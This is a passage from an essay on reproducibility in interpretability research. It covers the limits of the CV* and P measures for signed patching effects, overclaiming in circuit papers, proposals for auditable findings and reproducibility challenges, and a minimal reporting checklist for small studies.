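Suppose a head's average effect is 0.50 in the original study and 0.46 in the repeat. The mean is 0.48, s is 0.028, and CV* is 8.3 per cent. Another head scores 0.03 and −0.01, which is also a difference of 0.04, but its CV* is 399 per cent because the mean is only 0.01. For a head that scores 0.02 and −0.02, the mean is zero and CV* is undefined.

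Belz advises shifting scales that don't start at zero so that they do. This works for ratings from 1 to 5, where one subtracts 1. But a patching effect measured in logits has no natural minimum. Adding 1 to both of the second head's scores lowers CV* to 3.9 per cent, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.4 per cent, so the researcher could get almost any value by choosing the shift.

For signed effects, the difference in the original units, reported with its standard error, is more informative. If each study's average has an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference has a standard error of 0.028. A difference of 0.04 is then 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable for either head. Papers should also report whether the sign stayed the same.

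Belz has another measure, P, for findings about which system is better. It is the share of pairs that two experiments put in the same order, so measured values near zero cause no problem. For the ten heads in the two invented studies at the start, P is 41/45, or 0.91, where random orders would give 0.5. However, those studies selected entirely different heads at a threshold of 0.50, and neither P nor the rank correlation shows this.

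Researchers also should not copy Belz's reference values. A CV* below about 1 per cent counts as good for automatic metrics, and below about 12 per cent for human evaluations, when everyone assesses the same outputs under the same conditions. Belz points out that standards differ by field. Typical values are under 10 per cent for enzyme assays and over 300 per cent for measurements of virus concentration. CV* is also very imprecise with only two results. If the results are normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the sample standard deviation.

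### Claims that go further than the evidence

A paper can report its methods in full and still claim too much in its title. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They graded both the method and the wording on a scale with three levels:

1. Association: two things occur together.
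2. Intervention: changing one thing changes the other over a set of prompts.
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the output would have been different if a component had been different.

Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean something stronger than the method supports. For example, a patching experiment may show that changing certain heads changes the answer, but calling those heads "the circuit" also suggests that no other set of heads would suffice. Claims also often generalised from one distribution of prompts to others.

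Joshi and colleagues graded the wording of claims by assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a level. Many researchers use these verbs loosely, so the grading doesn't show that half of the claims are false. They call the exercise a pilot study and blame immature terminology, not unreliable findings. Even so, writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" and naming the prompts is easy and would close some of these gaps.

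Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want other researchers to keep checking findings after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour of a network. The two papers used methods that made their explanations impossible to compare directly, and a third paper later found both partly right.

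They propose a shared website to collect reproductions, negative results and criticisms, which are now scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. Researchers would turn the lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that a popular way of corrupting prompts was faulty, readers could look up every claim that depends on it.

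Minimum reporting standards have precedents, including one from 2001 for microarray experiments in biology. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines for interpretability to be similarly minimal, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The invented study, for example, has an entry for every item but may still have used the wrong list of Turkish words. The larger doubt is whether enough people would take part, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the website would be of little use without active contributors. They also acknowledge that the audits should be tested before anyone relies on them.

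Some conferences now give researchers a reason to do this work. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, set up a Reproducibility Challenge that invites people to strengthen a published study's baselines, find out which parts of its method matter, test it on other models or tasks, or improve its evaluation. The workshop welcomes negative results, which are often hard to publish. Its call for papers allows six pages for such work and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on several datasets and models. The workshop meets in Budapest on 28 October 2026, so it is too early to judge how the selected findings held up. NeurIPS, a much larger conference, is also adding an existing machine-learning reproducibility challenge as an official track, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026).

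Low participation could still be a problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that an earlier competition on standardised tests drew three teams for finding circuits and one for finding the variables a model uses.

### What a small study can afford

Most of the reporting list takes only writing time, and the invented report fits on a page. Saving the scores so that others can reanalyse them takes little storage. One score for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts takes about 130 megabytes, at four bytes per score. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that combines recording, attribution, intervention and evaluation in one pipeline, and uses it to reproduce two established studies. Such software may make it easier to share the exact order of the steps, though researchers still have to justify them.

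Retraining models and running every combination of choices take much more compute. Four choices with three options each give 81 analyses. Changing one choice at a time takes only nine, but it misses interactions between choices. A compromise is to run 20 of the 81 at random, which estimates the share of all 81 that support a given claim with a standard error of at most 10 percentage points.

A reasonable minimum for a study with one network and a small budget would be:

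1. State the population, and limit the claim to the network, prompts and languages tested.
2. Give the formulas in order and publish the table of scores.
3. Bootstrap the examples, apply the selection rule to each bootstrap dataset, and report how often each unit makes the list.
4. Run the same analysis on at least one null baseline.
5. Try a second aggregation rule and a second template, and report both results whatever they are.
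6. Show the result for each group beside the pooled one.

If researchers can run only one more experiment, it should test the broadest part of their claim. A claim about "classifiers" should be tested with a second training run, and a claim about "languages" with another language. A claim about one network on one template needs neither. Two training runs are too few to estimate how much runs vary, but if the second contradicts the first, the pattern does not hold in every run.
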